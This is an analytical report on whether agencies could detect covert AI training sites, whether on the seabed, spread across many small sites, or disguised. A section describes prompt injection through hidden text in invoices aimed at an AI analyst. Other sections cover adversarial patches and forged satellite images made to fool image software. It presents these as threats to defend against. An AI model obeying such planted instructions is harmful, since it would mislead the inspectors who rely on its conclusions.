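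Building beside a nuclear plant also narrows the search. The world has only a little over 400 power reactors, and an agency could photograph all of them every week and notice any new hall. The hall's purpose would be easier to hide, because companies now openly build data centers beside power plants. A new one would not look strange, and the agency would have to find out who was using it.

### On the seabed

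Underwater data centers are sealed capsules that companies place on the seabed and connect to the shore by cable. Seawater cools the machines, so there are no cooling towers or chillers. Microsoft kept 864 servers in such a capsule off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander operates a commercial cluster off the island of Hainan, in capsules that hold about 400 servers each.

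Existing underwater data centers use far less power than a large training cluster. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kilowatts, while Teague and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No one has independently verified an underwater capsule that large.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an undersea training run is feasible, but only for a state willing to accept large costs and delays. Undersea cables already carry much more power than the run would need, and cooling is easier than on land. But large clusters need constant repairs by hand, such as unplugging and replugging network connectors or cleaning dust from optical cables. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.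 If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip run would stop every half hour. Nobody can make repairs inside a capsule on the seabed, so the owner would need many spare chips and connections, or would have to keep lifting capsules out of the water.

#### Could anyone detect a running site?

Heat would rarely give away an underwater data center. Teague and colleagues assume capsules about 35 meters down, the depth of current commercial ones. In their most demanding case, with 200 megawatts in a small area of slow-moving water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit surface warming to 0.3 °C. Most coastal currents are faster, and sea temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In a lake or sheltered bay with almost no current, the surface would warm by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with deeper water.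 A satellite might notice that, so capsules would be harder to hide in calm water, even though installing them there would be easiest.

Sharper thermal images would not solve the problem. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite works at wavelengths poorly suited to measuring sea temperature, and the satellites that measure it accurately have much coarser resolution.

Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device could pick up a 100,000-chip site from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. Their formula gives 3 to 60 kilometers, but they narrowed the range because the formula understates how fast sound fades in shallow water. Their starting figure for loudness is also uncertain by about 15 decibels either way.

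A state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the listening device would usually have to be inside those waters. The American network that listens for submarines would help little, because it relies on sound traveling through a deep layer of the ocean that does not reach shallow coasts. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies. To confirm a sound's source, an agency would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which a state guarding the site could hear.

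#### Watching the builders instead

A seabed site is much easier to notice during construction than afterward. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a large site needs. Most cable ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Building large pressure-resistant capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build. Analysts could watch those countries' shipyards for unusual production.

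Agencies would miss this evidence if the owner finished the site before anyone started looking, or laid the cable as part of a wind farm. Repair ships would probably keep returning, though, to do the maintenance that training requires.

Teague and colleagues judge that breaking an agreement with an underwater site would be much harder than with an underground or disguised site on land. They expect the land sites to be somewhat easier to detect once running, but think this matters less than the difficulty of hiding underwater construction. Their judgment rests on reasoning about the obstacles, and they give no costs, delays or chances of detection for the land sites. Still, it suggests that an agency with limited resources should devote more of them to factories and mines than to the seabed.

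### Many small sites training one model

A covert project could spread its training across many buildings, each too small to attract attention. Jack Clark pointed out in his AI newsletter (*Import AI 398*, February 2025) that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

The most relevant methods belong to a family called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them, and continue. This reduces traffic between sites, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so some of the computing is wasted.

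Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in MIRI's treaty draft. Each site has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and the run can last about two years. The table shows the cheapest simulated arrangement for each of four sizes of training run.

| Training run | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the treaty draft's limit | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million |
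| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million |
| 3.8×10^25 FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 (an older type) | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion |

Spreading training across many small sites becomes extremely inefficient for the largest runs. By the formula for training time, 75,000 H100s at one site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 15 days instead of two years. A state that could hide one large site would have little reason to build 4,700 small ones.

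At 10^25 FLOP the small sites are affordable, but a state may not need them. The same 544 chips in one room would finish in about seven months and draw less than a megawatt, which satellite images and power records would probably not reveal. Sites of 16 chips are mainly useful against domestic police and inspectors who look for unregistered clusters. If they found one, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. A company hiding from its own government would benefit most.

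A state might hide a project better by splitting it among a few medium-sized halls. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which training on eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that held for large runs, eight halls of 1,250 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about six months, instead of the four months that 10,000 chips would take at one site. Each hall would draw less than 2 megawatts, and at that size a data center can no longer be reliably distinguished from other buildings in satellite images. The state would still have to obtain 10,000 chips, and eight times as many neighbors and electricians would see part of the project.

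#### MIRI's memory rule

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed a change to the treaty draft. The draft already banned owners from linking small sites together for training, but inspectors might never discover the link. The new rule would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

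The rule targets memory because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for example, have 4,000 gigabytes and stay just under the draft's limit on computing speed. The new rule cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Training an equally good model would then take about five times as many sites. This nearly doubles the cost according to the April post, but raises it by roughly 50 percent for a 10^25 FLOP run according to Rahman's full paper, published in May.

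The number of sites matters more than the cost, because each added site means more people know about the project. If two people at each site could expose it, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that someone does is 29% a year with 34 sites and 82% with 170. These figures assume that the technicians understand what they are installing and have someone safe to tell.

The rule does not cover the smallest violation. The cheapest way Rahman finds to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit uses two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which does not exceed the new limit. If four insiders each had the same 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a year, the chance of exposure would be 2% a year. In Rahman's simulation, even 10^26 FLOP takes far fewer sites than the tens of thousands that the April post gives as the reason secrecy would be impossible.

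#### What developers have actually done

Rahman's results extrapolate far beyond any published experiment. He based his key estimates of wasted computing on models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and networks with up to 250 times as many copies. He is confident that distributed training could pass the existing and proposed limits, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

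The largest published run of this type that he lists is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8×10^23 FLOP to train, about half the treaty draft's limit. It matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants each used eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under the draft even without the memory rule.

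In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models. Their computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen within the decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. A state that already owned the chips would not have that problem.

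#### Finding the network

Watching internet traffic is unlikely to be enough, because owners can disguise the regular exchanges between sites. Rahman calculates that a site could take part in a training run above 10^25 FLOP using under 40 megabits per second, which is less than the average upload speed of an American home connection. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that skilled developers might evade them. It names intelligence agencies as the alternative.

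Rahman expects whistleblower rewards and chip registries with location checks to work well against companies. Against states, he rates the registries as moderately effective and whistleblower programs as weak. Registries would also miss many chips that owners already have, because location checks can't be added to most of them.

Inspecting one site could expose the others if its computers held records of them. But Google researchers published a training method in April 2026 that keeps going when some sites drop out. If inspectors visited one site at a time, the others could keep training while their owners destroyed the evidence, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

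## What if the hiding side deceives the AI analyst?

The managers of a covert project can mislead an AI analyst by hiding evidence, which intelligence officers usually call denial, or by supplying false evidence, which is called deception. For example, they might put netting over a row of chillers, or file a permit that describes a data hall as a frozen food warehouse.

Deception can make the analyst confident of the wrong answer, where concealment would only leave a gap in the evidence. Suppose 90% of real cold stores have a certain permit, and the analyst assumes that only 1% of covert projects would. Finding the permit would then cut the odds that the building hides a project by a factor of 90. But if 90% of covert projects obtain the permit as cover, finding it shouldn't change the odds. The correct likelihood ratio therefore depends on how hard the other side is trying to deceive, which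 the analyst has to guess.

### What India hid in 1998

In late 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for an underground nuclear test at Pokhran, India. The American ambassador asked India to stop and showed officials the images, according to Robert Clark's *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021). India suspended the preparations, but its officials now knew which details had given them away.

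On 11 May 1998, India set off three nuclear explosions at Pokhran and surprised the US government. According to Clark, the crews had worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and local plants. They used code words in their communications and reportedly called one shaft "White House". Scientists traveled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site to look like maintenance soldiers in satellite images. Even senior cabinet ministers did not know about the decision, and Indian diplomats assured the Americans that there would be no surprise tests.

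Clark also repeats press reports that India created a diversion. It supposedly prepared a small air-defense missile for launch at a test range more than a thousand miles away, and added equipment to make this look like a test of a much larger missile that American analysts would want to watch by satellite. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official American review, told reporters he gave the story little credence.

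Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he summarized it at a press conference. Asked whether the surprise was an American failure or an Indian success, he answered "About equal." He blamed American officials for assuming that India's new government would think as they did and not risk the economic cost of testing. He also said that agencies collected more images than they could read. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) considers this a basic weakness in U.S. intelligence management. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that satellite images could have provided early warning if anyone had analyzed them in time.

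An AI analyst could have read every image of Pokhran as it arrived, but that might not have been enough. Jeremiah's team had ten analysts study the records for about five days. Even knowing that the tests had happened, they found only signs that something might have been going on, and similar activity had taken place at the site for years.

Reading faster would not have corrected the mistaken assumption about India's government either. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the 1998 election that the new government was unlikely to go openly nuclear. A language model trained on expert commentary from that year would probably have learned the same view. Jeremiah recommended consulting outside specialists and people who would argue for contrary explanations. An AI analyst could easily argue for such explanations if its users remembered to ask.

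The 1995 protest probably stopped a test, but it also showed India what to hide. An agency that publishes its evidence of a hidden data center would face the same trade-off, because every other covert project could learn from that evidence what to hide.

### Timing and decoys

The owner of a data center can't move a substation overnight, but can schedule some activity around satellites, whose orbits are predictable. Trucks can deliver chillers at night or under cloud, although radar satellites work in both conditions. Hiding heat this way would disrupt the project more. If the chips had to stop for an hour around each pass of a thermal satellite, the project would lose 17% of its computing time with four passes a day and 83% with twenty. The electricity meter would also record a drop in power use at each pass, which would be hard to explain if the owner claimed the building was a cold store.

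Decoys waste the searcher's time. A state could put empty fan housings on the roofs of a hundred warehouses, and an image screen would flag many of them. Fooling a thermal camera too would take real heat. A 10-megawatt heater running all year would use 87,600 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A state could afford that for a few decoys but not for hundreds. It would be cheaper to run ordinary cloud services in twenty similar halls, which would earn money and look the same from outside as the hall with the covert project.

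### Patterns that fool image software

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes image software fail to detect an object. To design one, an attacker runs the software on many pictures containing the pattern, adjusts the colors to lower the software's confidence score for the object, and repeats.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patches on a widely used but older detector they had adapted to find cars from above. They had complete knowledge of the detector. In simulation, strips on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence score by up to 86%. When they printed the patterns and photographed them from the air, a panel on the car's roof worked better than the strips.

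Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) limited their decal to colors their printer could reproduce, a size that fits on a vehicle's flat surface, and details coarse enough to be visible from altitude. They designed it using two models and tested it in simulation on a wider set. It fooled some models noticeably more often than a comparison decal of the same size, but against object detectors the gain never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. They detected no effect in a physical test, but that test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, so it doesn't contradict the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. The earlier physical experiments they review also produced conflicting results on how well such patches work outdoors.

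A decal 2 meters wide would be only about 7 pixels across in a satellite image with 30-centimeter resolution, too few for a detailed pattern. The roof of a 2,000-square-meter hall would fill about 22,000 pixels, so a much larger pattern might work there. But a human reviewer would notice a strange pattern, and a plain screen above the fans would hide them from both people and software.

These experiments used specialist software that finds or outlines vehicles, and the results may not carry over to the general-purpose models that an AI analyst would probably rely on. Of the models Shrestha and colleagues targeted, the closest to a general-purpose one takes the name of the object to look for as a text prompt. Restricting the decal to printable colors made it less effective against that model. General-purpose models can also read, so an owner could try the cruder method of painting a frozen-food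 company's name on the roof in letters 3 meters high, which would be about 10 pixels tall in a good satellite image.

### Forged satellite images

A state can also forge satellite images of a site instead of altering the site itself. During the war between Iran and the United States and Israel in early 2026, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, posted an image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that it was an AI-altered Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain. One sign of the forgery was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both images. Yet real satellite images did show damage to the American system, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. Exposing a forged image therefore doesn't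 prove that the event it shows never happened.

Forgery has also become easier for people without government backing. In July 2026, Google introduced AI-generated satellite images, then paused them after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

Software can spot many forgeries, especially when it was trained on similar ones. In *GDD*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) assembled 18,410 overhead images, some real, some wholly synthetic and some partly altered. They trained five detectors to separate real images from wholly synthetic ones, then ran three tests. The first used the same image generators and sources of real images as the training set, the second used new generators, and the third used new generators and new sources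 of real images.

| Detector | Correct, familiar material | Correct, new generators | Correct, new generators and new real sources | Real images called fake in the last test | Fakes missed in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% | 28% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% | 17% |

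The last test most closely matches an agency's situation, because a hostile state would choose a generator that the agency had not seen. Even DINOv3-sup, the detector with the fewest false alarms, would be a poor screen. If one image in a thousand were forged, 99% of the images it flagged would be genuine.

Older studies can make detection look more reliable. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained detectors on about 134,000 images from two earlier collections, both of which Arndt and colleagues criticize for poor quality and lack of variety. When Arndt and colleagues trained their five detectors on one of these collections, each scored at least 98% on it, but the average on other collections was 60%, where guessing would score 50%.

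Someone hiding a data center would be more likely to alter part of a real image than to invent a whole one. Arndt and colleagues also tested software that marks which pixels a forger has changed, scoring it from 0 to 1, where 1 means it marked exactly the right pixels. After training on an older collection, the software scored 0.95 on that collection and 0.27 on theirs. Training on their own images raised the second score to 0.80. Changes made by copying objects from elsewhere in the same picture remained among the hardest to find, and a forger could use the same method to cover a row of chillers with a copy of the bare roof next to them.

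An agency with its own satellites faces little risk from forged images unless someone breaks into its systems. Agencies and treaty bodies that rely on commercial or published images are more vulnerable, and their best check is another satellite's image of the same place. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to help show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were fake. This check depends on companies releasing images promptly. During the Iran war, Planet Labs extended its delay for high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

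### Text planted for the machine

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it studies as text, and it has to work out which instructions to follow. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a document. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to classify the buyer as a food distributor. A person would not see the text, but a program that extracts the invoice's contents would pass it to the model.

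Developers train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, which makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. A covert project can also keep trying. If each planted document had a 1% chance of working and the chances were independent, 500 documents would give about a 99% chance that at least one worked.

An agency can limit the damage by having a separate model read each document and pass on only a fixed set of details, such as names, dates and amounts. It can also search for hidden text, which may itself be revealing. Some honest companies hide text to influence search tools, but a frozen-food company has no obvious reason to hide instructions telling an AI what to conclude about its electricity use.

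False documents that contain no instructions to the AI analyst are probably the greater danger, because nothing about their form is suspicious. *Espionage in Our AI Future* points out that fabricators used to need an intelligence agency's help to produce convincing photographs, videos and documents, but generative AI now lets anyone make them. A covert project could use it to create years of delivery notes, staff photographs and customer complaints for a fake cold store.

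### Are people harder to fool?

Because copies of one model share their mistakes, a disguise that works at one site may work at every site. Suppose a state disguises 20 halls in the same way, and the disguise fools half of all human analysts. If a different analyst looked at each hall, the chance that all 20 escaped detection would be about one in a million. But if the disguise fools a model, copies of that model could miss all 20. Human analysts don't share every blind spot, though they can share some, as Jeremiah's account of 1998 shows.

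The adversary also can't test a disguise on the agency's human analysts, but it can download a model similar to the agency's and test thousands of variations on that. How much this helps depends on how similar the models are. Shrestha and colleagues' decal worked much better on some models than on others, which suggests that testing on a substitute is unreliable. An agency can make it less reliable by keeping its own model secret, using several models from different developers, and having people check a random sample of the buildings that the software has cleared. If the adversary stole the agency's model, it could test disguises on that model directly.

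An AI analyst can compare a cover story with far more records than a person would have time to read. For example, a real cold-storage warehouse uses more electricity in hot weather, buys refrigerant, advertises for forklift drivers and has trucks at its doors. The owner of a covert site can forge some of these signs, but can't change foreign suppliers' records or old satellite images.

A contradiction is weaker evidence of deception when honest records often contain contradictions too. Suppose the AI analyst makes 30 independent checks, each of which exposes a false story 5% of the time and wrongly contradicts a true one 2% of the time. At least one check would fail for 79% of false stories, but also for 45% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Three or more would fail for 19% of false stories and 2% of true ones, a ratio of almost 9. The AI analyst would need to know how often ordinary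 companies' records contain inconsistencies before it treated one as a sign of guilt.

### When both sides have strong AI

A state with a capable AI could test how well it has hidden a site by giving the AI everything a foreign agency might collect and asking it to find the site. The state could then fix whatever gave the site away and test again. Because the state knows where the site is, it gets feedback that agencies usually lack, at least about how its disguise performs against its own AI.

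The searching agency gains an advantage over time. A project's managers have to choose a disguise before they build, and every document they forge stays in somebody's archive, which the agency can search again each time its AI improves. A delivery record forged in 2026 would have to withstand analysis by the models of 2028, and the managers could not go back and correct a mistake that only the newer models can detect.

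A searcher with the better AI would have an advantage when the two sides dispute what existing data means, because its AI might notice inconsistencies that the hiding side's AI missed when rehearsing the deception. The advantage would be smaller where the searcher has no data. No AI can eliminate the heat from a large site, so small projects, which have fewer physical traces to explain away, would gain the most from good deception.

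The searcher could also lose its lead in AI to the project it is looking for. If the covert project trained a stronger model, the hiding state could use it to improve the disguise, forge better records and test them. The searcher's lead would be most useful early on, while the project was still ordering equipment such as chillers and its managers had only widely available AI.

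## How likely is a large covert project to be caught?

No intelligence agency has published how often it finds hidden data centers, so every figure for a covert project's chance of discovery is a judgment. Most published estimates are for how much computing power a state could hide from a competent search, which is a slightly different question.

### How much could a state hide?

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total | Main assumption |
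|---|---|---|---|
| A MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% of about 20 million (end of 2025) | A treaty is in force and governments accept intrusive checks |
| AI Futures Project, 80% range | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% of about 200 million (2029, in its story) | China starts diverting chips a year before a deal |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million | 5% of 20.2 million | Investigators use public ownership records |
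| Epoch AI, chips smuggled to China | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.5% to 8% of about 20 million | Smugglers face export controls, with no treaty |

The MIRI researcher assumes that inspectors would track nearly every new chip from the factory. The unmonitored chips would be ones hidden before the treaty or gaming processors adapted for AI. He says nobody knows the real number.

The AI Futures Project's Covert Project Supplement assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies the group recommends. It estimates that China could then hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American agencies might strongly suspect a diversion in many of these cases, so the amount that would escape suspicion is presumably smaller.

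According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could locate 98.5% of chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than a middle estimate. A reader of the supplement gave its median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be 0.75% of the 200 million in the group's story at the start of 2029, well inside the range. A member of the group replied that the 1.5 million did not yet account for detection. The group treats catching the diversion and finding the project later as separate chances. In one branch of its story, the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

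Smuggling provides a rough check on these shares. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggling is about 1.5% of the world total, just above the supplement's upper limit of 1.4%. A treaty with inspectors in chip factories should stop more smuggling than export controls do, and many smuggled chips may be in data centers that nobody tried hard to hide. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.4% is not an especially pessimistic upper limit.

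A small share of the world's chips could still do a lot of training. By the formula for training time, a cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in 11 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in about eight days. The MIRI researcher thinks there would probably be too few unmonitored chips to be a major concern, though he finds this hard to predict. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to break the limit, so if he is right, it would be because the treaty also restricts research.

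A stockpile of 1.5 million chips would be larger than Colossus 2, so the owner would almost certainly have to split it up. Suppose it filled 150 halls of 10,000 chips, each with a 2% chance of being discovered in a year. If those chances were independent, searchers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one hall that year. Finding one wouldn't necessarily lead them to the other 149, but it would show that the state was cheating.

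### How much time would the searchers have?

Searchers have more chances to find a project that takes years to become dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's branch with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents and uses about half of them for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that open projects use for this research.

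The group earlier estimated that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow progress about sixfold (range 3.5 to 8). If the same relationship held for a 200-fold cut, the covert project would be about 60 times slower (range roughly 18 to 120). Nobody has shown that the relationship holds for cuts that large, and the calculation doesn't account for ideas that leak from the open projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

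Over that time the AI Futures Project thinks discovery very likely, even without the better lie detectors and monitoring that reassure governments in its story. It is less sure of this, and its staff had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. The argument also depends on open projects having vastly more chips. A member of the AI Futures Project acknowledged that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under its plan, but might give one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry. After a decade of slow progress, such a project might be within a few years of superintelligence while nobody else was building it.

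The critic who had proposed dismantling the industry was less worried. He thought the chance of espionage uncovering a covert project was over 70%, and expected that the project's owners would then face bombing. He did not base the 70% on any record of past searches. He also noted that even a successful secret project would need factories, robots or weapons to turn its AI into power, and other states would probably notice those. That would give searchers another chance, though perhaps too late.

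### How chances add up

An agency searching for a large project would use several channels, such as satellites, financial records, intercepts and informants. Suppose each has a 30% chance of revealing the project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 76%.

If all four channels fail for the same reason, the chance of detection is only 30%. A state might have learned from a spy exactly what the agency looks for and avoided all of it. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If half of all covert projects were hidden so well that no channel worked, and each channel had a 60% chance of detecting each of the other projects, every channel would still have an average chance of 30%, but the combined chance would be about 49%.

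AI analysts could raise each channel's chance of detecting the project, but they could also make the channels fail together. Suppose they raise each channel's chance from 30% to 45%. Four independent channels would then have a 91% chance of finding the project, up from 76% without AI. If the agency used the same model for all four, and there was a 20% chance that the project's cover story would cause it to miss the project in every channel, the combined chance would fall to 73%, slightly worse than without AI. Using a different model for each channel would avoid some of this loss.

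The chance of catching a project over several years is also lower than the first-year chance suggests. Suppose half of all projects are badly hidden, with a 40% chance of discovery each year, and half are well hidden, with a 2% chance. The average chance in the first year is 21%. Searchers would find 51% of projects within five years, rather than the 69% they would find if the chance stayed at 21%, because they would catch most of the badly hidden projects early. Of the projects still secret after five years, 92% would be well hidden, and the chance of finding a given one in the sixth year would be about 5%.

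A state can also improve its odds by hiding for less time. With 10,000 chips already in place, a training run that breaks the MIRI draft's limit would finish in a day. Searchers would have to notice the preparations, which could last months, or find traces of the run afterwards.

### A target that keeps shrinking

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agreement that limits AI training has to stop the misuse of chips already under monitoring, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that somebody has hidden. For each task, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which a policy stops working. They conclude that finding hidden chips breaks down first.

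Monitored chips are easier to control because inspectors know where they are. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a data center are doing, they can cut its power, whether it holds 100 chips or 100,000. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production in the worst case. A secret chip factory might become feasible at a low enough threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

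Hidden sites get harder to find as they shrink, and searchers would have to find nearly all of them. Otherwise the agreement would limit only the computing power that states chose to declare.

Four of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit above which training is forbidden. The lowest limit is MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, and the highest, in two of the proposals, is 10^27. The table shows how many chips a covert project would need to pass each limit in about four months. The last three columns show how long it would take for the compute needed to get the same result to fall from 10^27 FLOP today to each lower limit, if better methods cut it by a factor of two, three or ten each year.

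| Training run | H100-equivalents for four months | Could searchers find the site if nobody disguised it? | Years at 2× | Years at 3× | Years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | Mostly | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | Much harder | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | Not from outside | 10 | 6.3 | 3 |

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate as the historical trend. Progress might speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, or slow down if governments restrict that research. At the threefold rate, a limit that inspectors could enforce against undisguised sites today would work for only about two years before the dangerous runs fit into sites near the edge of what satellites can identify.

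Disguise changes the scale at which covert projects become hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out disguised sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so detection may already be a problem at 10^27 FLOP.

More efficient chips would make the sites even harder to find, though chips wearing out would slow a covert project a little. The MIRI researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they break, but knows of no good estimate of how long they last. If a fifth of a project's chips failed each year while its training methods became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much useful training as the year before.

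The AI Futures Project would therefore let the world's computing power grow but slow the improvement of methods, because methods spread to covert projects while chips in monitored data centers don't. One critic in the group's public discussion doubted that regulators could slow that improvement more than twofold, since officials would struggle to judge which published changes made models smarter. With a twofold slowdown, a threefold gain would take two years, and a 1,000-fold reduction would take 12.6 years instead of 6.3. That would be long enough for the group's plan, which aims to finish by 2040, but would leave little margin if the slowdown started late or worked less well.

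Another participant asked what would happen if somebody discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could run it on hidden chips without the other noticing. Being able to detect large data centers would no longer be enough to catch a covert project.

### Can a threat work if nobody sees the violation?

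*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on states being able to see a rival's bid for superintelligence in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold has argued that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. States can't sabotage a project they never notice, and they could attack a project that isn't what they think it is.

The evidence on detection partly supports this objection. A rival that had found a large site would be watching its buildings, chips and power supplies, which don't reveal when a research team has found a better method. If a small team made the decisive advance on a few chips, the large site might not look dangerous until its owners used the advance there.

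On the other hand, deterrence does not require certainty of detection. Suppose a government expects to gain G if its covert project succeeds and to lose L if a rival discovers it. With a probability p of discovery in time, the project is worth attempting only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G ÷ (G + L).

A 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government if the loss from being caught would equal the gain from succeeding, and 25% is enough if the loss would be three times the gain. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring gains nine times as large as the penalty would go ahead unless it thought discovery at least 90% likely. The government acts on its own estimate of the chance of discovery, which may be too high if it overrates foreign intelligence, or too low if its officials are overconfident about their disguise.

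Supporters of strict agreements also dispute that leaders would want to cheat. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the critic who gave the 70% estimate argued that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to build superintelligence in secret. Another participant replied that fear would lead the two sides to set a lower limit, but however low it was, each side would still be tempted to exceed it because a slightly stronger AI would bring more power.

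A treaty could reduce the observability problem by making each state responsible for showing that it complies. The MIRI researcher expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would demand whatever access they needed, and would spend billions of dollars on better verification if existing methods left them in doubt. This answers Arnold's objection only if such a treaty exists and the states involved would rather open their sites than risk an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an approach meant to work without a treaty.

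Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with a treaty, states following the AI Futures Project's plan would have to trust each other's initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The initial declarations matter most for a covert project because chips left out of them are never counted. He adds that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, though by the group's own assessment many of the systems it needs do not exist yet. He also argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its technology and leaders change.

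As a partial substitute for finding a hidden project, an international authority could run its own closely supervised project with only as many chips as it expects the hidden one to have. This would give governments a rough idea of what the hidden project could achieve. The MIRI researcher is undecided about this idea because the supervised project could itself produce the dangerous system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. The results would also be only as reliable as the guess about the number of hidden chips.

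### Why nobody knows the detection rate

An agency can't calculate its detection rate from discovered cases such as Fordow alone, because it would also have to know how many projects it missed. Koopmanschap and Barten say the smallest hidden site searchers could find depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information.

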